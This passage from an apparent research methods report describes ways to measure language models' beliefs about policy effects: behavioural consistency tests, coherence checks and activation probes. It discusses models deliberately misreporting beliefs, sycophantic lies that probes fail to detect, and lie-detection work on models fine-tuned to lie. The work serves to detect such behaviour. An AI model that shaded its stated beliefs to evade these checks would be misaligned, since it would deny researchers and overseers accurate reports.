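Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 30 percent probability of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 40 of them. If 18 of those 40 have the disease (45 percent) and only 12 of the other 60 do (20 percent), the model's diagnoses contain information about the disease that its stated probabilities lack. Yamin and colleagues looked for this extra information with a statistical test of conditional independence. To measure how much there was, they trained one predictor of the disease on the stated probability alone and another on both the stated probability and the model's diagnosis, then compared their squared errors on new cases.

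An agent that reports random numbers and acts at random would pass the sufficiency test, so a second requirement is that choices move with beliefs. For each action a, let d be how much better that action is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. Let q be the share of cases in which the model takes that action at stated probability p. The average

$$m(p)=\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a$$

should never fall as p rises. To test this, Yamin and colleagues sorted the stated probabilities into five equal groups and computed the share of each action in each group. They then had a computer search for the values of d, on a scale from 0 to 1, that made the smallest step from one group to the next as large as possible. They call this smallest step the margin. Suppose diagnosing the condition has d = 1, deferring 0.5 and ruling it out 0. If the shares are 10, 30 and 60 percent in one group and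 20, 40 and 40 percent in the next, m rises from 0.25 to 0.40. A margin above zero means that every change in the mix of actions went the right way, and a negative margin means that no values of d can make sense of the choices.

The monotonicity test is lenient because the search chooses d. A model would pass even if it diagnosed the disease less often when it reported a higher probability of disease, since an agent that wanted wrong diagnoses would do the same. This neutrality about what a model wants is an advantage when studying unknown values.

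Yamin and colleagues ran both tests on GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The four medical tasks were structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and colic in crying infants, with 200 cases each. The sufficiency test failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. The margin was clearly above zero in 9 combinations, not clearly different from zero in 6, and clearly negative in one, Llama 4 Scout on childhood fever.

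| Model setting | Average error reduction from adding the action (95% interval) | Tasks with a margin clearly above zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 2 of 4 |

Although all 16 combinations failed the sufficiency test, knowing the model's action improved predictions by only about 5 or 6 percent in every setting except Llama, and in half of the combinations the improvement was not distinguishable from zero. Noise in the stated probabilities would also produce failures. If a model has a stable belief but reports it with an error of ten points, its decision is a second measure of that belief and will carry information missing from the report. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a model is withholding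 information. Averaging several answers before running the test would make it more informative.

Passing both tests would not show that a model is honest. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, some near-rational agent with exactly the stated beliefs would behave in the same way, so no further test of this kind is possible without assumptions about the model's preferences. They compare passing to a failure to falsify the report, and say the tests cannot rule out deliberate misreporting. For example, a model that halved every probability before stating it would pass both tests, because the halved numbers contain the same information and put the cases in the same order. Uniform halving would do little harm to a comparison of preferences, since the estimated weights would double to compensate, but understating the benefits only of policies the model disfavored would seriously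 distort the comparison.

To apply the tests to policies, the researcher should use an action that depends on only one of a policy's effects. A model's support for a rent limit is unsuitable because it depends on evictions, building and several other effects at once, so it need not rise or fall with any single belief. A better choice would be the model's advice to a cement supplier considering a depot that will be profitable only if the city permits more than 6,000 new homes in three years. That advice should follow the model's forecast of permits, regardless of its view on rent control. The researcher can then run the monotonicity test with only the forecasts and the advice. The sufficiency test also requires outcomes, so the researcher would have to use real policies whose effects became known after the models' training data ended.

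### One belief behind sixteen answers

If any single answer is a noisy reading of a belief, it makes sense to take many readings and check whether one belief could lie behind all of them. This is what Smolin and Wilder did. They assume that for each case the model has a hidden degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, and that its answers to different questions about the case are independent once z is known. A stated probability is a random draw centred on z. A yes-or-no decision j follows

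$$\ln\frac{\Pr(a_j=1)}{1-\Pr(a_j=1)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\ln\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0$$

The constant α sets how high z must be before "yes" becomes the more likely answer, and β sets how sharply the probability of "yes" changes around that point. Because β is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The formula would fit a model badly if its answers were mostly unrelated to each other.

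Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a hidden-role party game, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher average. Three questions asked for a likelihood, as a number, a rating and a range. The other 13 asked for decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 came in three sets of four, which stated a probability threshold, how much worse one mistake was than the other, or the terms of a bet. These three versions were equivalent for an agent that is indifferent to risk. For instance, a threshold of one third is equivalent to a missed case being twice as bad as a false alarm, and to a bet at two-to-one odds.

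After fitting the statistical model to some of the cases, they inferred z for each new case from one group of answers and used it to predict the other answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases predicted in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable AI models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference.

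The most useful result for the questionnaire is that, for the best models, the stated probability alone predicts nearly as well as all the other answers. Smolin and Wilder compared the two by counting only the concordance above 0.5. If the full set scored 0.90 and the probability alone scored 0.87, for example, the probability would recover 0.37/0.40, or about 92 percent. The actual figure for the best models was over 90 percent. A single number was a noticeably poorer summary for weak models.

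This also helps interpret the failures that Yamin and colleagues found. Smolin and Wilder repeated a version of the sufficiency test using the belief inferred from all 16 answers, and found little leftover information for highly capable models, less than 5 percent in relative terms. We would expect this if noise in single reports caused much of the failure. But the test was easier to pass because the decisions under test were among the 16 answers used to infer the belief.

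In a related experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then sampled five probabilities after each piece. Typically, about half of the variance in the probabilities reported for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The reports generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same piece of reasoning, so the reasoning seems to affect what the model decides as well as what it reports.

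This has a practical consequence for repeats. Let s² be the variance of a single report and ρ the share that comes from the reasoning. With m pieces of reasoning and n answers after each, the average has variance

$$s^2\left(\frac{\rho}{m}+\frac{1-\rho}{mn}\right)$$

With ρ = 0.5, averaging 25 answers given after one piece of reasoning leaves 52 percent of the variance of a single answer, while averaging five answers from five fresh conversations leaves 20 percent. The average over fresh conversations is also the right quantity for the comparison, because the model states its preferences in other conversations, each with its own reasoning.

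### Bets that contradict stated confidence

Pal and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about whether models act on their stated beliefs. They asked seven models for probabilities on open questions from Metaculus, then showed each model the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its own beliefs. A model that gave an event a 40 percent probability should bet on it when the market's probability is 30 percent and against it when the market's probability is 50 percent. No model bet in the right direction more than 79 percent of the time under any version of the test, and in many cases the GPT models bet in the wrong direction more often than the right one.

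Noise could explain part of this. If a model's true belief is 5 points from the market price and its reports have a standard deviation of 10 points, the stated number will fall on the wrong side of the price 31 percent of the time. But noise can't explain errors in more than half of the bets. Partial deference to the market can't explain them either, because a model that moved part of the way towards the price would still bet in the same direction, only less. Some of the models may have bet on the outcome they thought was more likely instead of the one they thought was underpriced. A model that gives an event a 20 percent chance when the market price implies 10 percent should bet on it, even though it probably won't happen.

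The models were applying some rule, since their bets pointed the same way 85 to 90 percent of the time under two different instructions about how to value winnings. The fault may therefore lie in the betting rather than the stated probabilities. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar result with penalties for wrong answers. The models' stated confidence was often informative, but they kept answering when the penalties made abstaining the better choice.

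Smolin and Wilder's evidence deserves more weight for current models because their tests included GPT-5.6, whereas Pal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and smaller models. Smolin and Wilder found a steady improvement with capability. Their weaker models often required better odds to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in another way, and this effect largely disappeared in the strongest. Unlike Pal and colleagues' bets, theirs involved no market price, so the improvement may partly reflect an easier question. Either way, the result is a reason not to use bets as the main measure of belief when some of the compared models are weak.

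### Probabilities that break the rules

Stated probabilities can also contradict each other. A model might give a 70 percent chance that rents will rise and a 60 percent chance that they won't, which add up to 130 percent. The classic way to measure such incoherence is to imagine someone betting against the model. Suppose a full bet pays 1 if it wins. Someone who sells the model half a bet on each outcome collects 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65 and pays out 0.5 whatever happens, for a certain profit of 0.15. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar computed the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked for 15 models, using 14 linked questions about a stock's return on the following day. They also show that this profit equals the smallest amount by which the most-changed answer must move to make all the answers consistent. It averaged 0.002 (0.2 percentage points) for GPT-OSS-120B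 and 0.199 (about 20 points) for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately.

Context that should not matter affects how coherent a model's forecasts are. A note saying that the person asking felt optimistic, or had a gut feeling of "around 70%", sharply raised GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, and even a remark about having had coffee had a measurable effect. Naming the company also made the forecasts less coherent, which is another reason to leave the city in the rent questionnaire unnamed. Averaging five repeats helped only a little because most of the repeats were identical.

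Putting all 14 questions in one prompt removed nearly all of the incoherence. In the questionnaire, however, a model given both "will rise" and "will not rise" in one prompt can make its answers add up by subtraction, without forecasting any better. If the questions are in separate conversations, the researcher can see the contradiction and correct for it.

A particularly demanding check is whether a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) used 160 texts to which exactly one of three labels applied, and asked whether each label applied and whether it did not. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote out its probabilities, their sum differed from one by 0.12 on average. When the probabilities were instead taken from the model's chance of producing "yes" as the next word, the average difference was 0.29, and the model rejected both the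 statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. The written answers leaned slightly towards "yes", while the next-word probabilities leaned strongly towards "no". Using one method for some models and the other for the rest would therefore make the models appear to differ in belief where they don't.

Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, compared the effects of negating a claim and paraphrasing it. In their simulations of online opinion, each model stated the probability of a claim after seeing what its neighbours thought. Qwen3-4B's probabilities for a claim and its opposite added up to 1.18 on average, rather than 1. In a controlled version with three small models, negating a claim caused a discrepancy two to ten times as large as paraphrasing it did. Testing only paraphrases would therefore have made the answers look fairly stable.

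Averaging a model's answer to a claim with one minus its answer to the opposite claim cancels any general tendency to say yes. If a model gives 0.70 to "rents will rise" and 0.48 to "rents will not rise", the corrected belief is (0.70 + 0.52)/2 = 0.61. This forces the two forms to agree, but it doesn't guarantee that the corrected belief is accurate. By the final round of Imel and Qi's simulations, the average beat the better of the two original wordings in only one of the three models.

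Incoherence matters more here when it varies from policy to policy. If a model adds five points to every answer, no correlation changes, but the error is often uneven. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities instead of text. Its contradictions were concentrated where it was uncertain, and most policy forecasts fall in that range.

Whether a model's beliefs are coherent is also a separate question from whether they guide its choices. Yamin and colleagues checked whether the risk a model stated for a patient equalled the average of the risks it stated after being told one more fact, weighted by the probability it gave each version of that fact. The errors were usually much larger than those of a simple statistical model, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this coherence test. People are often incoherent and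 still act on their beliefs, so a failed coherence check is a reason to take more measurements rather than to exclude the model.

### Politically and morally charged questions

Developers don't train models to be careful about taking sides on kidney disease, stock returns or werewolves. Some of the social science experiments may have touched on politics, but the models only had to predict how other people would respond. It is still largely unknown whether a stated belief about rent control, immigration or policing is as good a measure as one about kidney disease. A limited search in October 2026 found no study that had run Yamin and colleagues' tests on contested political facts.

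The closest evidence comes from Imel and Qi, who gave Qwen3-4B a set of 48 real claims from 25 fact-checking organisations. The probabilities it assigned to a claim and its negation again added up to more than one. This shows that the yes-saying problem extends to this kind of material, but the model is very small, and some negated claims differed from the originals in tense or modality.

Other studies cover charged subjects but measure opinions. *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* compares models' stated opinions and ethical values with what they do in matching situations. In one example, a model that says all children should finish their education must advise a struggling pupil who may leave school. A mismatch could come from the model's values, its forecasts or both. Neuroscience News reported an experiment in which GPT-4o's view of Vladimir Putin shifted to match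 an essay it had written about him, and shifted further when the model appeared to have a choice about writing it. The same kind of effect would bias a forecast made after a model expresses a preference, although the experiment did not measure any factual belief.

Stated beliefs are probably less trustworthy on controversial subjects, because training gives models more reason to hedge there. A researcher can check this by including some uncontroversial policies, such as a change to parking permits, and comparing how often models refuse, contradict themselves or answer exactly 50 percent on each kind. A researcher can also compare a model's forecast of building under rent control with its advice to the cement supplier. If the forecast is much lower than the advice implies, the model's opinion of rent control may have biased the forecast.

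### A minimum protocol

For each effect of each policy, two people independently write a version of the question, and each version also has a negated form. Every model answers each of the four forms in five fresh conversations, reasoning the same way as when it states its preferences. That makes 20 answers for each effect of each policy, or 4,000 per model across five effects and 40 policies. Each model also gives 100 answers about the city without a new policy.

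The opposite of asking what share of households move is asking what share stay. Some quantities, such as the number of building permits, have no natural opposite. For permits, the researcher can ask for the probability that the total will exceed 6,000 and, separately, the probability that it won't.

The estimated belief is the average over the four forms, after turning the negated answers round:

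$$\hat b=\tfrac14\left[\bar q_1+(1-\bar q_1^{\,\prime})+\bar q_2+(1-\bar q_2^{\,\prime})\right]$$

Here each barred q is the mean of five answers to one version, and a prime marks its negated form.

The same answers give an estimate of reliability, the share of variance in a measurement that comes from the thing measured. The researcher computes each model's beliefs once from the first version with its negation and once from the second, then correlates the two sets across the 40 policies. If the correlation is r, the reliability of the combined measure is approximately

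$$R=\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

so a correlation of 0.6 gives a reliability of 0.75. The formula assumes that the two versions are equally good and that their errors are independent. Correlating repeats of one version instead would overstate reliability, because a misleading phrase pushes every repeat in the same direction. GPT-OSS-120B's nearly identical repeats would have earned almost perfect marks.

Each model needs its own reliability estimate for each effect. Estimates from published studies can't be reused, because reliability depends on how much the true beliefs vary as well as on the noise. Yamin and colleagues chose their heart patients so that the true risks were spread roughly evenly from 0 to 1. If a model's beliefs were spread the same way, a single answer with an error of 0.10 would have a reliability of about 0.89. If the model's beliefs about 40 housing policies have a standard deviation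 of only 0.10, the same error gives a reliability of 0.50, and averaging five independent answers raises it to 0.83.

A model's answers can be highly reliable and still have a consistent slant, since a model that always plays down evictions will do so in every version of the question. The researcher should therefore run the monotonicity test on a subset of policies, with a neutral decision for each effect. They should also publish each model's refusal rate and average contradiction between negated forms alongside its reliability. If a model refuses too often to give a usable estimate for an effect, the researcher should record its belief as missing instead of filling in 50 percent.

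## Reading beliefs from a model's internal activations

Developers train models to handle sensitive questions carefully, and this training can distort a model's stated beliefs. A researcher with access to the model's activations can try to estimate a belief without asking the model. This estimate, called a probed belief, usually comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that turns activations into a probability.

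Outside researchers cannot probe closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude because they can see only the text these models produce. If a comparison includes a closed model, using stated beliefs for every model is better than mixing stated and probed beliefs. Researchers can still probe the open models to see how often their stated and probed beliefs differ.

### Building a probe

The researcher starts with a thousand or more statements, half of them true and half false. "The city of Paris is in France" gets the label 1, and "The city of Paris is in Australia" gets 0. The true and false statements should match in length, style and subject, or the probe may learn to detect those differences instead of truth.

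The model then splits each statement into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each of which computes 4,096 numbers per token. Researchers usually record the last token's activations, because a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point and only the last token's can reflect the whole statement.

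If h is this list of numbers, the probe is

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+c),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here w is a list of coefficients, one for each activation, and c is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its coefficient, adds up the products and the constant to get a score, and converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. Researchers fit the probe by choosing the w and c that make the labels as probable as possible, without changing the model. They often call w a truth direction, because moving the activations along it raises the score fastest.

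A probe with 4,096 coefficients can sort its training statements well using features unrelated to truth. The researcher should therefore test it on topics that were absent from training. Another check is a control task, training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If the control probe does almost as well, the original probe's success is weak evidence about the model. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gets 0.

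No single layer is best for every kind of statement. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For simple facts about cities, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4. For arithmetic, or for counting how many of five cities are in Germany, they became accurate only in much later layers. It is therefore sensible to try all the layers, choose one using some of the topics, and test it on others.

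The last step is calibration. About 80 percent of the new statements that the probe scores at 0.8 should be true. If fewer are, the researcher can rescale the scores with two more constants, estimated on statements not used to fit w. But a calibrated probe isn't necessarily a good measure of the model's confidence. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite of what he says. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them. Similarly, a probe estimates how likely a statement is to be true given the model's activations, and the model itself may be more or less confident.

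### Probes that need no labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to find a truth direction without telling the probe which statements are true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a question can't have both "yes" and "no" as its answer. For each question, they wrote one text that answers "yes" and one that answers "no", and recorded the activations for both. They subtracted the average activations of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and did likewise for the "no" texts, so that the probe could not simply detect the last word. They then looked for a probe that makes this loss small, on average over all the questions:

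$$L=\left[p^{+}-(1-p^{-})\right]^2+\min(p^{+},p^{-})^2$$

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the "yes" text and the "no" text. The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two add up to one. Without the second term, a probe could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 for every text. A pair of 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

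Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method was 71.2 percent accurate, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. In the most promising result, Burns and colleagues first showed a model called UnifiedQA a series of wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the method's accuracy did not fall (82.1 percent before and 83.8 after). This suggested that a probe could recover the correct answer from a model's activations even when the model's own answer was wrong.

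Many properties other than truth are consistent in this sense. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, there is a possible probe that tracks it with zero loss. They also showed the problem in practice, using a task in which the probe should tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the unsupervised probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompt instead mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the film, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a better normalisation, but removing one prominent feature doesn't guarantee that the next most prominent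 one is knowledge.

Levinstein and Herrmann tried contrast-consistent search on plain sentences and their negations. Its accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent, on a measure that cannot go below 50, usually because the probe had learned which sentences contained a negation. They also point out that the loss is lower for extreme answers. If a model is 60 percent sure of something, a probe that reports 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, while one that reports 0.99 and 0.01 has almost none. So even a successful probe of this kind would be unsuitable for measuring how likely a model thinks it is that rents will rise.

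### How far truth probes generalise

Probes trained on labelled statements can also fail, as Levinstein and Herrmann's did on negated sentences. On negated scientific facts, the probes did worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised their accuracy only to between 53 and 60 percent.

Poulis and colleagues found the same reversal in Llama 3.1 8B, but only in some layers. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC close to 0 on statements containing "not". In the middle layers, the probe worked on both kinds of statement. Whether a sentence is affirmative or negated seems to be represented in earlier layers than whether it is true. This can't fully explain the 2023 result, because Levinstein and Herrmann used three of the last nine layers. They also used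 small neural networks rather than linear probes, and an older model, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest recent test, which used Llama 3.3 70B and five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical behaviour. Probes scored an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and transferred well to the other four. The probes almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lies, where the model abandoned its earlier answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise (AUROC about 0.55). A single probe trained on all the kinds, including the sycophantic lies, did well on everything.

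Other work is less encouraging. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes often failed to transfer between question-answering tasks in three smaller models, although probes trained on one set of general-knowledge questions worked on others. The truth directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular. Ying and colleagues reply that the ordinary angle between two directions is misleading because activations hardly vary along most of their thousands of dimensions. They adjust the angle for how much the test statements' activations vary in each direction. The adjusted measure accounts for 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transfer, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary one. It is also easy to interpret, because it equals the correlation between two probes' scores on the same test statements.

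The researcher can check the probes without labels for the policies by training two probes on different topics, applying both to the statements about rents and evictions, and correlating the scores. A low correlation means that at least one probe is measuring something other than belief. A high correlation is only weak evidence that both measure belief, because they may share a fault.

The choice of training statements also affects how well a probe works. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found that a probe trained on word definitions, which cover many subjects, transferred better than one trained on the locations of cities. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple facts generally did better on MMLU exam questions than probes trained on MMLU itself.

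Ying and colleagues report that their probes transferred between facts and ethics. A probe trained on facts could also separate "I told the jury the correct information" from unethical behaviour. They count this as a success, but it is a problem for comparing values, because such a probe may be partly measuring approval. If so, it could give a low score to "evictions will rise" because the model disapproves of evictions, which would cause the same problem as asking whether a policy is harmful. The researcher should therefore test the probe on unwelcome true statements and on welcome false ones, such as "No child died of malaria in 2020". If the welcome falsehoods score higher than neutral falsehoods, the probe needs more unwelcome truths and welcome falsehoods in its training data.

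### From settled facts to contested forecasts

A truth probe requires statements that the researcher can label with confidence, which rules out claims like those in the questionnaire. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of the claim that a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment. A probe that had learned to detect common belief would pass every test on the capitals of countries, but on rent control it would detect common belief instead of the model's forecast.

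Forecasting also takes more computation than recalling facts. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model can recall the answer, and that they fail when it has to compute and store intermediate results. A model can't recall how many homes an invented city will build under a rent limit. It could work this out in writing first, but its final activations would then largely reflect that text, and the probe would add little information beyond the model's stated belief.

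It may be better to train the probe on forecasts instead of facts, using the model's own answers as labels. The researcher asks the model about several hundred uncontroversial policies, such as changes to bus timetables or parking permits, and fits a regression that predicts each stated probability from the activations. They then apply the probe to rent control, where the stated probabilities are more suspect. This gives a probability on the right scale, and the researcher doesn't have to decide who is right about economics. However, the probe will reproduce any bias that affects the model's answers on every subject, and it works only if the model represents likelihood in the same way for parking and for rent. The researcher can test part of this last assumption by leaving a few uncontroversial subjects out of the training data and checking the probe's predictions on them.

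### Probes for several models

A probe works only for the model it was trained on. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers per token, twice as many as Llama 3.1 8B, and even in two models of equal size, the 17th number in one has no particular relation to the 17th in the other. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained separate probes for each of eight models and chose the layers separately for each. Researchers can therefore compare only the probes' outputs, by giving every model the same statement and reading the probability from that model's own probe.

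Training all the probes on the same truth labels can make the models look more alike than they are, as Levinstein and Herrmann's example of the uncle shows. Suppose model A believes the accepted answer to every question in some field and model B believes the opposite. Probes trained on the accepted answers will read A's beliefs correctly but reverse B's, so the two models will appear to agree completely.

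The bias can also arise in capable models, though none is as perverse as B. A model's activations probably contain a good deal about both what people say on a subject and what the model itself expects. Both help to predict the labels, so the probe will use both. Suppose each probe's score is an equal mixture of common opinion, which is the same for both models, and the model's own expectation. If common opinion and the two models' expectations vary equally and are unrelated to one another, the scores will still have a correlation of 0.5. The researcher could then wrongly attribute an agreement in preferences to shared forecasts.

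Probes trained on accepted answers can draw on something the models share instead of on what each model believes. Training each probe on different facts doesn't fix this, because the accepted answers all describe the same world. Using each model's own stated probabilities as labels helps, because the labels then differ wherever the models do. To check the probes, the researcher can look for uncontroversial questions on which two models firmly and repeatedly give different answers. If the probes show the models agreeing on those questions, the probes are drawing on something shared.

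### Beliefs that a model encodes but does not use

Even an accurate probe may read information that plays no part in the model's choices. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by reading a belief from a model's activations and then changing it. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user wanted. The user has fixed preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time, which the model can gradually infer. The model's beliefs here are about a person instead of a policy, but they affect its choice in the same way, by determining which option has the highest expected utility.

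One study compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned one version on the recommendations of an ideal assistant that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the other on the flights the user actually preferred. The Bayes-trained model made the same recommendation as the ideal assistant 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the model trained on users' preferred flights. Probes could read beliefs about the user from both models, but the beliefs read from the Bayes-trained model were closer to the ideal assistant's.

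To change a model's belief about the user, Tsvilodub and colleagues took the 500 training cases in which the ideal assistant was most confident that the user liked, for instance, late departures. They averaged the model's activations over those cases and blended the average in equal parts with its activations on new cases, across eight layers and 33 tokens. A model that uses the belief should switch to a different flight in the cases where the ideal assistant would, and keep its recommendation in the others. The Bayes-trained model responded correctly 77 percent of the time, with the two kinds of case weighted equally, compared with only 52 percent for the answer-trained model. Blending in random numbers of the same overall size barely affected the Bayes-trained model.

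Tsvilodub and colleagues take this to mean that the answer-trained model doesn't use the beliefs it encodes, which is a little too strong. They chose the layers and tokens to suit the Bayes-trained model, and inserting that model's beliefs into the answer-trained model raised the latter's score from 52 to 61 percent. But another experiment supports the weaker claim that the answer-trained model leaves some of its information unused. Feeding its probed beliefs into the expected-utility formula gave recommendations that matched the ideal assistant's nine percentage points more often than the model's own did. For the Bayes-trained model, the gain was only two points.

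If a model encodes a belief but doesn't use it, controlling for that belief would remove too little of the agreement, and the researcher couldn't tell this from the probe's accuracy. In the Bayes-trained model, the belief was still readable in the upper layers, but changing it there didn't affect the recommendation. Ying and colleagues found something similar with truth. Adjusting Llama's activations along directions specific to one kind of statement made the model slightly better at preferring correct answers to wrong ones, while adjusting them along the direction that worked for every kind made it slightly worse. The researcher should therefore choose the layer and probe partly by how interventions affect the model's output, as well as by AUROC.

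The housing policy test reuses the cement supplier who will profit from a new depot only if the city builds enough homes. The researcher averages the model's activations over texts about cities where building is about to boom, blends that average into the model's activations while it reads about the rent limit, and asks the model whether the supplier should open the depot. If blending in the average makes the advice more favourable but blending in random numbers doesn't, the model is using the belief. Editing a single layer may not be enough, since Tsvilodub and colleagues found that changing one token in one layer had no effect.

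The flight study also shows how calibration can fail. The researchers trained their probes on users who chose consistently. When some choices were random, the ideal assistant became less certain, but the probed beliefs stayed too extreme. Flattening them removed most of the error. A probe trained on settled facts will probably also be overconfident about forecasts. Nobody has an ideal assistant there to show how much flattening is needed, so it is safer to rely on the order of the probed beliefs than on their exact values.

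### When stated and probed beliefs disagree

Martorell and Bianchi give a reason to be careful about treating a probe as the truth and a conflicting answer as evasion. They compared probes with models' ratings of their own inner states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) over 100 conversations per model. Where rating and probe were positively and significantly related, the probe explained 2.0 percent of the variation in the ratings when read before the question and 13.6 percent when read just after it. Asking the question shifted the probe readings by about three standard deviations, but so did asking about the length of the model's last reply. A rating was more closely related to the probe for its own state than to the other three probes in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state.

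These figures are for reports of inner states, so they don't carry over to forecasts. A mood is supposed to exist before anyone asks about it, but a model that has just read about a rent limit may not compute anything about evictions until a question brings them up. Its answer would then have no earlier belief to match. A belief can affect a preference only if it is present when the model chooses, so the most relevant activations are those from the preference conversation, just before the choice. Reading them requires a probe trained at that point in the text, because one trained on the ends of factual statements may not work.

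Some disagreement between a model's stated and probed beliefs is measurement noise. If the stated beliefs have a reliability of 0.8 and the probed beliefs 0.6, the two will have a correlation of only about 0.69 even if they measure exactly the same thing. If the observed correlation is much lower, the researcher should check which policies the two measures disagree on. Disagreement only on contentious policies suggests that the model is hedging or that the probe is detecting approval of a policy instead of beliefs about it. If they disagree just as much on uncontentious policies, such as parking permits, the probe is probably faulty.

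The best way to choose between the probed and stated beliefs is to see which better predicts the model's behaviour, such as its advice to the cement supplier on policies not used to train the probe. Yamin and colleagues' sufficiency test also works on probed beliefs. If the probe has no clear advantage, the stated belief is the better default, because asking is hard to beat. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that simply asking models whether their own statements were truthful gave an average AUROC of 0.82, even though some of the statements were lies the models had been fine-tuned to tell. Its best method, which asked a model fine-tuned for honesty, reached 0.88.

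If neither measure clearly predicts better, the researcher should run the whole comparison with each and publish both results. Averaging the measures would hide their disagreement, and choosing between them after seeing the residual agreement would let the researcher pick the result.

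## Estimating how each model weighs consequences

### From beliefs to weights

Once a researcher knows what a model expects from each policy, the model's values appear as weights on those expectations. Suppose a consequence either happens or does not, and the model gives it probability b. Its contribution to the utility of the policy is

$$b\,V_{\text{yes}}+(1-b)\,V_{\text{no}}=V_{\text{no}}+b\,(V_{\text{yes}}-V_{\text{no}})$$

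so raising b by one point always changes the utility by the same amount. The weight is the difference between the two values. For a quantity such as the number of evictions, the weight is the change in utility for each additional eviction. Adding up the consequences of policy i gives

$$u(i)=a+\sum_k w_k\,b_k(i)+r(i)$$

Here u(i) is the model's fitted utility for policy i, a is a constant, each w is a weight, each b is a measured belief, and r(i) is the remainder that the beliefs do not explain. The researcher runs a separate regression for each model, choosing the weights that minimize the sum of the squared remainders.

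Suppose two models each assign a utility of −0.05 to every extra eviction per 1,000 households and +0.0004 to every new home. Both expect a rent limit to prevent 10 evictions per 1,000 households. The first model also expects the limit to result in 1,000 fewer new homes, so its utility for the policy is 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1. The second expects 2,000 fewer, which gives 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The first model therefore favors the limit and the second opposes it, although their weights are identical.

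The remainder can contain values too. If a model thinks landlords have a right to set their own rents whatever the effects, that objection lowers its utility for a rent limit regardless of what it forecasts. The remainder also includes noise and any effects missing from the questionnaire.

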